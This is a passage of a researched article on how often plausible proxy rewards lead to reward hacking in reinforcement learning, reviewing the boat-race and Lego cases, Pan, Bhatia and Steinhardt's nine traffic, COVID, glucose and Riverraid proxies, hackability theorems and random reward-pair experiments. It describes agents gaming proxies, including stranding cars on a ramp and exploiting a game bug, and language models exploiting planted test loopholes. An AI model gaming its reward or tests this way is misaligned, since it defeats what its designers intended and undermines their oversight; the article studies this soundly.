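# How often natural proxy rewards lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments

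## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and ways to count it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error in an environment, often a simulator or a game. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug nearer to where it belongs and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Training changes the policy gradually, over many tries, so that the agent earns more reward.

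The goal of training is to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from one try, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. Because the environment and the policy usually both involve some chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over all the ways a try could go.

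The designer has to supply the reward, and their goal is often hard to put into a formula. The true reward represents what the designer wants, but it is often unknown or impractical to compute during training. The agent is instead trained to maximise a proxy reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what has become the standard example of an agent earning a high proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets,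 timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Here the points are the proxy reward, and finishing the race fast is the true reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. The learning algorithm worked as designed and found a high-scoring policy.

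An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from the effects of a flawed specification. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, agents in the game CoinRun earned reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

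### Natural proxies

A natural proxy is a reward that a competent designer would write in good faith. The boat-race score qualifies, since OpenAI trusted it enough to put the game into an internal benchmark. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes another example, from a robotics task in which the agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block is stacked but also when it is upside down. The agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

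*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests that designers make such choices by picturing a range of typical behaviour and picking a measure that tracks the goal within it. Someone who wants traffic to flow might pick average vehicle speed, because among ordinary human drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper turns this idea into a formal definition based on correlation. The weakness is that the measure can fail on behaviour the designer didn't picture. In the Lego case, a designer picturing a robot arm that stacks blocks would not have upside-down blocks in mind.

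Much of the experimental work uses proxies other than natural ones. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) draw pairs of reward functions at random and blend them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. This lets them run thousands of experiments with little compute, but they choose the distances themselves, so the distances don't show how close real designers get to the true reward.

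Other researchers plant a flaw on purpose. In *SimHack* (2026), language models write solutions to coding problems. Code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and a further 3 for passing either the genuine tests or a weaker check that a deliberate loophole exposes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that demonstrations of reward hacking have typically relied on artificial interventions. Researchers can use a planted loophole to learn how readily a model exploits an existing flaw, but not how often rewards designed in good faith have one.

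An agent that maximised the true reward with its sign reversed would do terribly, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this should not count as hacking, since the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. Any rate of reward hacking therefore depends on which proxies researchers include, and the boundary between natural and unnatural proxies is blurry. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote the nine proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) to study misspecification, but the proxies resemble ones an engineer might choose.

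### Why collections of examples give no rate

The boat race is one of many similar cases. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of agents that satisfied the literal objective without doing what its designers intended, and they called such behaviour common. Those 60 failures could have come from a hundred proxies or a hundred thousand, because nobody recorded the proxies that worked. Engineers have nothing to submit to such a collection when a reward function works as intended.

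People who compile examples also choose them for being surprising. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) comes from a neighbouring field in which programs improve by mutation and selection. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and picked a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. They mostly leave out staged tests of bad behaviour, so their collection is better evidence of what happens unprompted. But it also includes successes, such as a famous winning move by a Go program, so the 26 anecdotes are not a count of hacks.

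Some of the bias leads to undercounting rather than exaggeration. Both collections note that most stories of this kind spread by word of mouth and are never published. The number of known failures is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and neither collection records how many proxies were tried.

Without that second number, people familiar with much the same cases have summed them up very differently, and all of them could be right. OpenAI wrote that imperfect proxies often work well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues judged in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that, with some care, hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice when agents train on learned reward functions. Laidlaw and colleagues call it a common phenomenon.

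The strongest wording came in a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. abergal (2021) posted the call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021. Jacob Steinhardt wrote the section on measurement, *Measuring and forecasting risks*, with input from Beth Barnes. He described the hacking of objectives as "ubiquitous for simple proxy objective functions". He cited the boat-race post and Krakovna's list for this kind of hacking, but neither can show that it is ubiquitous.

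The call did, however, ask for the missing evidence. Steinhardt defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity associated with the phenomenon, such as a learning curve, and ruled out single anecdotes, thought experiments and theorems. He ranked the knowledge he wanted, from finding any example, through systematic study and learning whether the problem grows or shrinks with scale, to a quantitative account of that growth. He also wrote that null results would be valuable. They matter for estimating a rate, because a literature that publishes only successful demonstrations cannot show how often reward hacking occurs, any more than a list of anecdotes can. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), which Open Philanthropy published in April 2022, announced $14,459,002 in recommended grants across the call's research directions, including measurement. To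 the knowledge of Skalse and colleagues, Steinhardt's study with Pan and Bhatia was the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking.

### Tests for reward hacking

A rate needs a rule for what counts as a hack, and researchers have used at least four.

The strictest rule concerns what is possible in principle and involves no training. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if the proxy reward and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, even though it still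 omits the kitchen.

This rule is of little use for measuring how often proxies lead to hacking, because it would count nearly 100 percent of them as hackable, good and bad alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem that, when policies can mix actions in any proportion, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

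Hackability has a looser definition for coding tasks, where an automatic check such as a test suite, called a verifier, decides whether a language model's output earns reward. A task is hackable if its verifier rewards at least one wrong solution, whether or not any model finds it.

Karwowski and colleagues track the true reward as they optimise the proxy increasingly hard. If the true reward peaks and then declines, they record a Goodhart drop, named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The size of the drop is how far the true reward falls from its peak to its final value, and any drop above zero counts.

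Pan and colleagues compare agents with different optimisation power, meaning how effectively an agent can search for high-scoring policies. They vary it by changing the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. A proxy fails if more capable agents earn less true reward than weaker ones. This test is relevant to future agents because a reward function that is harmless today may become harmful as agents improve.

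Laidlaw and colleagues compare the optimised policy with a reference policy, the ordinary behaviour that made the proxy look sensible, such as a standard model of human driving. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns. They wanted a definite threshold because there is no clear line between poor results and mediocre ones. A language model that produces nonsense to score well on a learned reward has plainly hacked it, but it is less clear whether one that gives merely dull answers has done so.

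The same training run can count as hacking under one of these rules and not under another. Suppose ordinary drivers earn a true reward of 40, and a trained traffic controller climbs to 70 and then slides to 55 as its proxy score keeps rising. This is a Goodhart drop, and stopping earlier would have kept the true reward 15 points higher. But the controller still beats the ordinary drivers, so this isn't hacking under the reference-policy rule. Now suppose another controller climbs steadily from 10 to 35 and stays there. It shows no drop, yet it does worse than the drivers. If its proxy score is high, it has exploited the proxy; otherwise it just hasn't learned much.

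### What to count

Even under a fixed rule, the rate of reward hacking depends on the unit counted. Pan and colleagues count proxies and find that five of their nine fail. In the *SimHack* experiments, the unit is a single attempt, and each piece of code that a model writes is labeled "hack", "correct" or "other".

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) uses an automatic detector to look for reward hacking in 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. About 78 percent of the detector's flags are correct, and it catches about 82 percent of the real cases. False flags and missed cases nearly cancel in the total count, since 100 flags would correspond to about 96 real hacks, but they may not cancel within a single environment. A more serious limit is that the episodes come from only 15 environments, so they provide far fewer than 15,247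 independent observations of how good people's reward functions are.

The measured rate of hacking can vary widely with the unit counted, as an invented example shows. A laboratory writes two proxies for each of five tasks. It trains ten agents on each of the ten proxies, which gives 100 training runs, and then lets each trained agent make 100 attempts. Seven proxies never lead to hacking. The other three, each from a different task, lead to hacking in eight, three and one of their ten runs. An agent that has learned to hack does so in half of its attempts.

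| Unit | Hacked | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one hacked proxy | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Proxies hacked in at least one run | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Training runs that end in hacking | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Attempts that are hacks | 600 | 10,000 | 6% |

All four rates are correct. A study that started from the three proxies already known to be flawed would report a fifth rate, 12 runs out of 30, or 40 percent. The proxy rate also depends on the number of runs per proxy. If the laboratory had trained only one agent per proxy, it could expect to catch hacking on 1.2 of the ten proxies, because it would usually miss the proxy that fails in one run out of ten. More runs can only raise the proxy rate, but they don't tend to raise the share of runs that end in hacking.

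*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and make them safe. It computes no pooled figure across incompatible outcomes, partly because of differences of this kind. It also does not treat reported cases of frontier models exploiting their tests as estimates of how common such exploitation is.

Counting proxies and counting trained agents give different results in real data too. In the study by Pan and colleagues, five of nine proxies failed, including one that rewards average speed when the true goal includes short commutes. Separately, they trained agents of various sizes on that proxy and labelled 23 of the resulting policies as acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous ones. Only 7 of the 23 were problematic, so an engineer who had trained just one of those agents would probably have seen nothing wrong.

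## Nine hand-built proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published the first systematic count of failing proxies at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators, trained agents of many sizes on them, and reported the result for all nine, including the four that did no apparent harm. Their agents were small neural networks that learned a single task from scratch, so the study is a historical baseline rather than a measurement of current systems.

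### The four simulators

Pan and colleagues wanted tasks in which a designer has to balance several goals at once. Three of their four simulators imitate real control problems, and the fourth is a video game.

The traffic simulator mixes a few self-driving cars with simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. One policy controls all the self-driving cars. It receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets each self-driving car's acceleration. One road layout is a highway with an on-ramp. The other is a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, with one to four self-driving cars among 10 to 20 human drivers.

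The COVID simulator models infection in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Social-distancing rules have five stages. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the current stage. Stricter rules help public health but hurt the economy.

In the glucose simulator, a patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals and wears a sensor that takes noisy blood sugar readings. Every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose based on the last four hours of readings and doses. The simulator extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

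Riverraid is an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The agent receives the raw pixels of the screen and picks one of 18 actions, which are combinations of moving and shooting.

### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by what is wrong with them.

Misweighting means that the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations but give them different relative importance. If a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration (to cut carbon emissions), a proxy that penalizes acceleration too little is misweighted.

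In an ontological error, the proxy and the true reward use different considerations to capture the same concept. For example, congestion could mean long commutes or low speeds, and a designer who cares about commutes might reward speed.

A proxy has a scope error when it covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, if a city monitors speed only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much, an agent can push congestion onto local streets.

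The nine proxies and the verdicts on them are as follows.

| Simulator | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
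| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political cost | Health penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political cost | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Smoothness counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
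| Riverraid | Points | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The glucose row uses cost as the true reward, as Pan and colleagues do in the text of their paper. The paper's summary table instead lists the simulator's objective as minimising health risk.

### How they tested the proxies

For each pair, Pan and colleagues trained agents on the proxy reward alone and then scored them on the true reward. They could do this only because they had written both rewards.

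They repeated the training with networks of different widths and depths, whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. If the true reward dropped as the networks grew, they recorded the proxy as misaligned. If it dropped abruptly at some size and the agent's behavior changed with it, they recorded a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change like water freezing.

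Network size is an imperfect measure of optimisation power, since a bigger network doesn't always make a more capable agent. As a check, Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one simulator. In Riverraid they trained for longer. In the traffic simulator they changed how finely the policy could set a car's acceleration, by rounding each action to the nearest multiple of some step. In the COVID simulator they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information.

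The true reward fell in all three checks, but in two of them the proxy reward did not clearly rise. It stayed roughly constant with finer acceleration and showed no clear trend with more testing, where the true reward fell only slightly. These two results still count against the proxy, because it didn't reflect the stronger agents' worse performance on the real goal. But they are weaker evidence that the agents had found something to exploit, since the agents gained little on the proxy.

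### Which proxies failed

In tests that mainly varied network size, five of the nine proxies failed, four of them in sudden shifts. The totals differed widely by kind of error.

| Kind of error | Proxies | Failed | Failed with a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The sample is too small to conclude that leaving something out of a reward, or swapping it for something else, is more dangerous than getting a weight wrong. If the four failures among the eight misweighted and ontological proxies were assigned at random, one kind would get at least three of them in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 49 percent. The result for misweighting also depends on how wrong the weights are, which Pan and colleagues chose. An acceleration penalty ten times too small and one that is slightly too small both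 count as misweighted.

The failures also cluster by simulator. Three of the four traffic proxies failed, as did one of the two COVID proxies and the only glucose proxy. Neither of the two Riverraid proxies failed.

The sudden shifts make it harder to catch a bad proxy by testing it on weak agents first. A designer can notice a smooth decline in true reward as agents get larger and stop, but with a sudden shift, the smaller agents all look fine until the next size up behaves differently. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends would not be enough to keep such systems safe.

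### The highway merge

The best-known of the nine proxies rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Cars on an on-ramp must merge onto a busy highway, and the policy controls the self-driving cars among them.

Policies with small networks learned to merge the self-driving cars onto the highway. Highway cars had to slow down to let them in, which lowered the average speed slightly, but everyone got where they were going. Policies with larger networks kept the self-driving cars stopped on the ramp. With nobody merging, highway traffic ran freely, and the average speed of all the cars went up because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp. Average commute time also went up, because the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

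Suppose, for example, that 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp cars merge and all 22 travel at 20 metres per second, every trip takes 50 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the highway cars can travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed, including the two stopped cars, rises to about 23. The highway trips now take 40 seconds, but if the ramp cars are still waiting after five minutes, the average trip has lasted 64 seconds, and that average keeps rising while they wait.

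A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, because its speed can't go below zero, but it can add any amount to the average commute time. The two measures agree as long as all the cars move at similar speeds, as a designer picturing ordinary traffic would expect. They diverge when a few cars stop for good, and the larger networks found that arrangement.

### The COVID and glucose cases

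One COVID proxy includes public health and the economy but omits politics. The larger networks learned to tighten restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before there was much sign of infection. This scored well on the proxy because it kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also includes a political penalty for imposing restrictions before people can see a reason for them.

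That cost is large. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, reuse the simulator and print the formulas that they credit to Pan and colleagues. The true reward for one day is

−10*C* − 10*P* − 0.1(*s*/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δ*s*|

where *C* is the fraction of the population in a critical condition, *s* is the stage of the rules from 0 to 4, Δ*s* is the change in stage since the day before, and *P* is the political cost. *P* is zero unless the agent raises the stage while fewer than 0.5 percent of people are infected, critically ill or dead. In that case it is the square of the shortfall as a share of the 0.5 percent: 1 if nobody is infected, and 0.25 if the figure is 0.25 percent. The proxy is the same formula without *P*.

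The penalty for a day at the strictest stage is 0.1. When nobody is infected, the political penalty alone for tightening the rules by one stage is 10, as much as 100 days at the strictest stage, and a whole run in that version of the simulator lasts 192 days. An agent trained on the proxy is penalized only about 0.03 on the day it goes from stage 0 to stage 1. It isn't surprising that the agent ended up far from the true goal, and the same proxy might have been judged differently if the political penalty had been smaller.

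People could also disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong, since many epidemiologists would call early action prudent. It counts as a failure here because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward. A designer who didn't care about political cost would have been pleased with the larger networks.

This problem is more serious for the glucose proxy, which is based on a standard medical measure of a patient's risk of an acute episode of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward reflects the priorities of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment, counting insulin at $0.32 per unit and emergency visits at $1,350 each. Larger networks reduced the health risk more than smaller ones did, but they also used more insulin, and the overall cost of treatment rose gradually with network size.

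So the agent made the patient healthier at a higher price, and the study counts this as a failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill's version of the cost formula makes the choice of true reward look even odder. It assigns a cost of about 13 cents to each five-minute reading below the healthy range, so one unit of insulin costs as much as 12 minutes of low blood sugar. It assigns no cost to high blood sugar, which insulin treats, unless the patient dies.

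Laidlaw and colleagues later swapped the two rewards, treating health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does the same and describes an agent that sacrifices the patient's health to save money, which most people would recognise as reward hacking. The original version shows that cost and health diverge under optimisation, but it is poor evidence that a designer who picks a clinical risk score will regret it.

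### The proxies that held up

One of the two Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues called a "pacifist run". They used the game score as the true reward. Players score by destroying enemies, so a penalty for shooting seems likely to lower the true reward.

The proxy penalised shooting, but the game also awards points for passing checkpoints. Agents with larger networks shot less but steered better, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose along with the proxy reward. A proxy can penalise the most obvious way of achieving the goal and still work if it happens to reward another available way. A designer would have had trouble predicting this from the proxy's formula.

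Some of the agents, however, found a simulator bug that let them halt the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The plane stayed alive without firing a shot, which earned a high pacifist reward, but it couldn't reach a checkpoint. This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, much like the boat that circled in a lagoon. Pan and colleagues describe the behavior but still list the proxy as harmless, because their test concerns the trend across network sizes, and that trend was good. They don't say how many agents used the bug.

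The other Riverraid proxy gives too little weight to smooth movement. It passed the test on network size. But when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training, they used a Riverraid proxy with the same kind of flaw, and the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell. They describe the true reward as points and smooth movement in one place and as survival and smooth movement in the other, so the two experiments may not use exactly the same pair of rewards. If they do, whether the proxy is harmful depends on whether optimisation power is measured by network size or length of training.

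In traffic, the proxy with too small a penalty for acceleration did no harm as networks grew, most likely because it stayed very closely correlated with the true reward. For a separate experiment on detecting bad behaviour, Pan and colleagues labelled policies as acceptable or problematic, including two sets trained on misweighted traffic proxies. In these sets, 7 of 10 policies for the highway merge and 9 of 12 for the bottleneck were problematic. Only two of the nine proxies are misweighted traffic proxies, and the paper doesn't make clear whether both sets use the lane-change proxy, on different roads, or one uses the supposedly harmless acceleration proxy.

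The fourth is the COVID proxy that penalizes health costs too little. It is the only one of the four that nothing in the paper counts against.

### Correlation between proxy and true reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether the five failures came from bad proxies that a designer would have noticed by checking them against the true goal. To do this, they measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. For a given network size, they took two saved versions of the agent, one from the first 1 percent of training and one from the point where it earned the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and compared its proxy and true rewards across the runs.

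In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even for proxies that led to hacking. It was lower for the trained agent than for the early one, but still high. As one would expect, pairs with a very high correlation, such as the one with the acceleration proxy, showed no hacking. The only negative correlation came from the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, and that pair showed the most hacking.

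These facts are compatible because the check compares runs of the same agent, while a proxy is judged by comparing different agents. For example, an agent that always imposes COVID rules too early will face a mild epidemic in some of its 30 runs and a severe one in others, and the mild runs will tend to score better on both rewards. The correlation is then positive, even though the early rules do political damage in every run. Checking a proxy against a single policy's runs can't reveal a loss that all of those runs share.

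Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so a designer using this check could not reliably tell a close proxy from a loose one.

The other safeguard they tried was detecting bad policies after training. Each detector measured how far a new policy's choice of actions departed from that of a trusted policy, which people had already judged acceptable. Three such detectors did well on some tasks, but on at least one task each, they rated a problematic policy as further from the trusted one than an acceptable policy less than 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

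### How far the five in nine can be trusted

Five of the nine proxies failed, or 56 percent. If the nine were independent draws from a larger population of proxies, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share that fail would run from about 21 to 86 percent, so either a minority or a large majority of that population could fail.

Even that interval overstates the evidence, because the nine proxies weren't sampled from any population. Pan and colleagues set out to build misspecified rewards, and they describe all nine as misspecified. They started with the true reward and removed or changed part of it. An engineer usually starts with a vague goal and writes down the best measure that comes to mind, and nobody knows how often the result resembles one of these nine. Four of the nine also share the traffic simulator, so they are hardly independent of one another.

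Some of the nine proxies are more natural than others. A sensible designer might choose average speed, a clinical risk score or a speed sensor placed near the merge, but would be less likely to penalize shooting when the goal is a high score in a shooting game. The shooting penalty is one of the four proxies that did not lead to reward hacking, so leaving it out would raise the rate of hacking from 5 in 9 to 5 in 8.

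The count could rise or fall depending on how each case is judged. If better health at a higher price is not a failure, the glucose case no longer counts and the total is 4 in 9. Counting the drop in true reward with longer training in Riverraid would make it 6 in 9, and counting the halted plane as well would make it 7. These readings range from 44 to 78 percent, before allowing for chance.

The rate also depends on the range of network sizes tested, and a proxy that passes in one range can fail in a wider one. The networks were tiny. The trusted policy for the highway merge with average speed, for example, had a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless someone found countermeasures. Their data fit that expectation for five proxies, but in the pacifist run the larger agents did better at the real goal.

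The study shows that harmless and harmful proxies can look much alike as written. In the same simulator, underpenalizing lane changes led to a sudden failure, but underpenalizing acceleration apparently did not. The study's strongest evidence is its worked cases, especially the highway merge, where the mechanism is clear and doesn't depend on a disputable choice of true reward.

### Later use of the simulators

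Three of the four simulators have become standard tests for methods of preventing reward hacking, but researchers have mostly stopped using Riverraid. Laidlaw and colleagues use the other three to study proxies that track the goal in ordinary conditions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use them to test a way of repairing a faulty reward by asking which of two runs is better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, released in 2026, adapts the highway merge and pandemic simulators for work on preventing reward hacking.

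Other researchers treat the simulators as ordinary control problems. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a method using a language model as the optimiser beat conventional reinforcement learning on traffic and glucose with the same number of simulator steps allowed. Network size, the main factor Pan and colleagues varied, is no longer the only source of optimisation power on these tasks.

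The repair study trains on average speed, on a pandemic reward without political cost and on the cost of diabetes treatment. These proxies were chosen because they lead to bad behaviour, which suits a test of a remedy. The later papers omit the proxies that passed in 2022, so a reader who knows only those papers will see these simulators produce reward hacking every time.

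## Randomly drawn reward pairs in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues drew both the true rewards and the proxies at random, which avoids the objection that researchers who build proxies by hand pick ones likely to fail. Their environments were small enough for a computer to solve exactly. In 19.3 percent of their 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They represented policies geometrically, in the same way that Skalse and colleagues had when proving that almost every proxy is hackable.

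### Occupancy measures

The picture starts from the occupancy measure, which is a list with one entry for every combination of a state and an action. Each entry adds up the chances that the policy takes that action in that state at each time step, with later steps discounted. In symbols,

η(*s*, *a*) = Σ γ^*t* × P(the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*)

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over all time steps from zero.

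Suppose an agent starts in state A, moves to state B and stays there forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. The entry for moving from A to B is 1. The entry for staying in B is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, and all other entries are zero. If the reward is −1 for the move and 0.5 for each step spent staying in B, the return is 1 × (−1) + 9 × 0.5 = 3.5.

The same sum works for any policy and any reward function. Multiply each entry of the occupancy measure by the reward for that state and action, add up the results, and you have the expected return:

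*J* = Σ η(*s*, *a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)

Expected return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of two other policies, its expected return is halfway between theirs.

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't average their occupancy measures. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway where one policy always goes left and another always goes right. An agent that tosses a coin once and sticks with the result has an occupancy measure halfway between the two, but one that tosses a coin at every step wanders around the middle.

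Each policy's occupancy measure can be plotted as a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction.

### Nearly every proxy is hackable

When policies can choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues mention only the constant case in their abstract, but their theorem includes both.

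Skalse's later summary for the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, sketches a proof for agents that can remember their past. Suppose two reward functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. Then some policy must be the best on both, and some policy the worst on both. An agent could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow either the best policy or the worst one from then on. If the coin picks the best policy half the time, the agent's average reward is halfway between the worst and the best on both functions.

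If another policy lay 60 percent of the way up on the true reward but only 40 percent of the way up on the proxy, the coin-tossing agent, at 50 percent on both, would do worse on the true reward and better on the proxy. The two rewards would then rank these policies in opposite orders, which we assumed could not happen. So every policy must lie at the same fraction of the way up on both rewards, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

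Policies that depend only on the current state need a different argument, because their actions can't depend on an earlier coin toss. In the space of occupancy measures, points with equal return form parallel hyperplanes. If the proxy's hyperplanes aren't parallel to the true reward's, some small step from any interior point increases the return under one reward and decreases it under the other. The policies at the two ends of that step make the proxy hackable.

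The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Skalse and colleagues showed that each of these sets contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The cleaning robot's proxy, which gives equal reward for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, is unhackable only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days averages 1.5 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although the owner would prefer the first.

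Skalse and colleagues also proved a positive result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. For any true reward, there is a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet is unhackable on that set. They find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Along the way, some pair of policies must swap places in the ranking, and the two tie just before they swap. The reward function at that point gives equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

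*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to the positive result, that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a tie between them makes the proxy constant. The correction is minor, but even the corrected result is of little use to designers. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and so six pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues found that for each ordering a reward function can produce, only one of the six pairs can tie without making the reward constant. An environment with ten states and four actions has about a million deterministic policies, and a proxy that only ties a few of them is hardly a simplification. In the later summary, Skalse describes such proxies as small perturbations of the true reward that are unlikely to be useful in practice.

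The negative result is so sweeping partly because the definition is symmetric. A policy that solves climate change would have a high true reward and might leave the dishes dirty, so its existence makes a dishwashing reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to come across such a policy while learning to wash dishes. Finding out how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward requires optimising many proxies.

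### Drawing environments and rewards

Karwowski and colleagues used four families of environments.

| Family | What happens | Range of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | The agent moves in four directions or waits, on a square grid with exits in two opposite corners | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 |
| Cliff | The agent crosses a grid to the far corner and may slip off the bottom row, with a 50 percent chance at each move beside the edge | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 |
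| RandomMDP | The agent moves between states according to randomly drawn probabilities | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
| TreeMDP | The agent takes one of two branches at each fork; half of the endpoints end the run and the rest lead back to the start | 2 to 9 levels |

The reward depends only on which state the agent reaches. In most of the environments, Karwowski and colleagues drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each final state and between −1 and 0 for every other state. Falling off the cliff gave a reward as low as −5. In some of the grids, they chose a random route between the two exits and gave every step on it a reward of zero. They then set between 10 and 90 percent of the values to zero, and repeated everything with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99.

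For each environment they drew two reward functions in this way. The first, *R*₀, was the true reward. They blended it with the second, *R*₁, to get a series of ten proxies:

*R*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*R*₀ + *tR*₁

The proxy is almost the true reward when *t* is near 0 and contains almost none of it when *t* is near 1.

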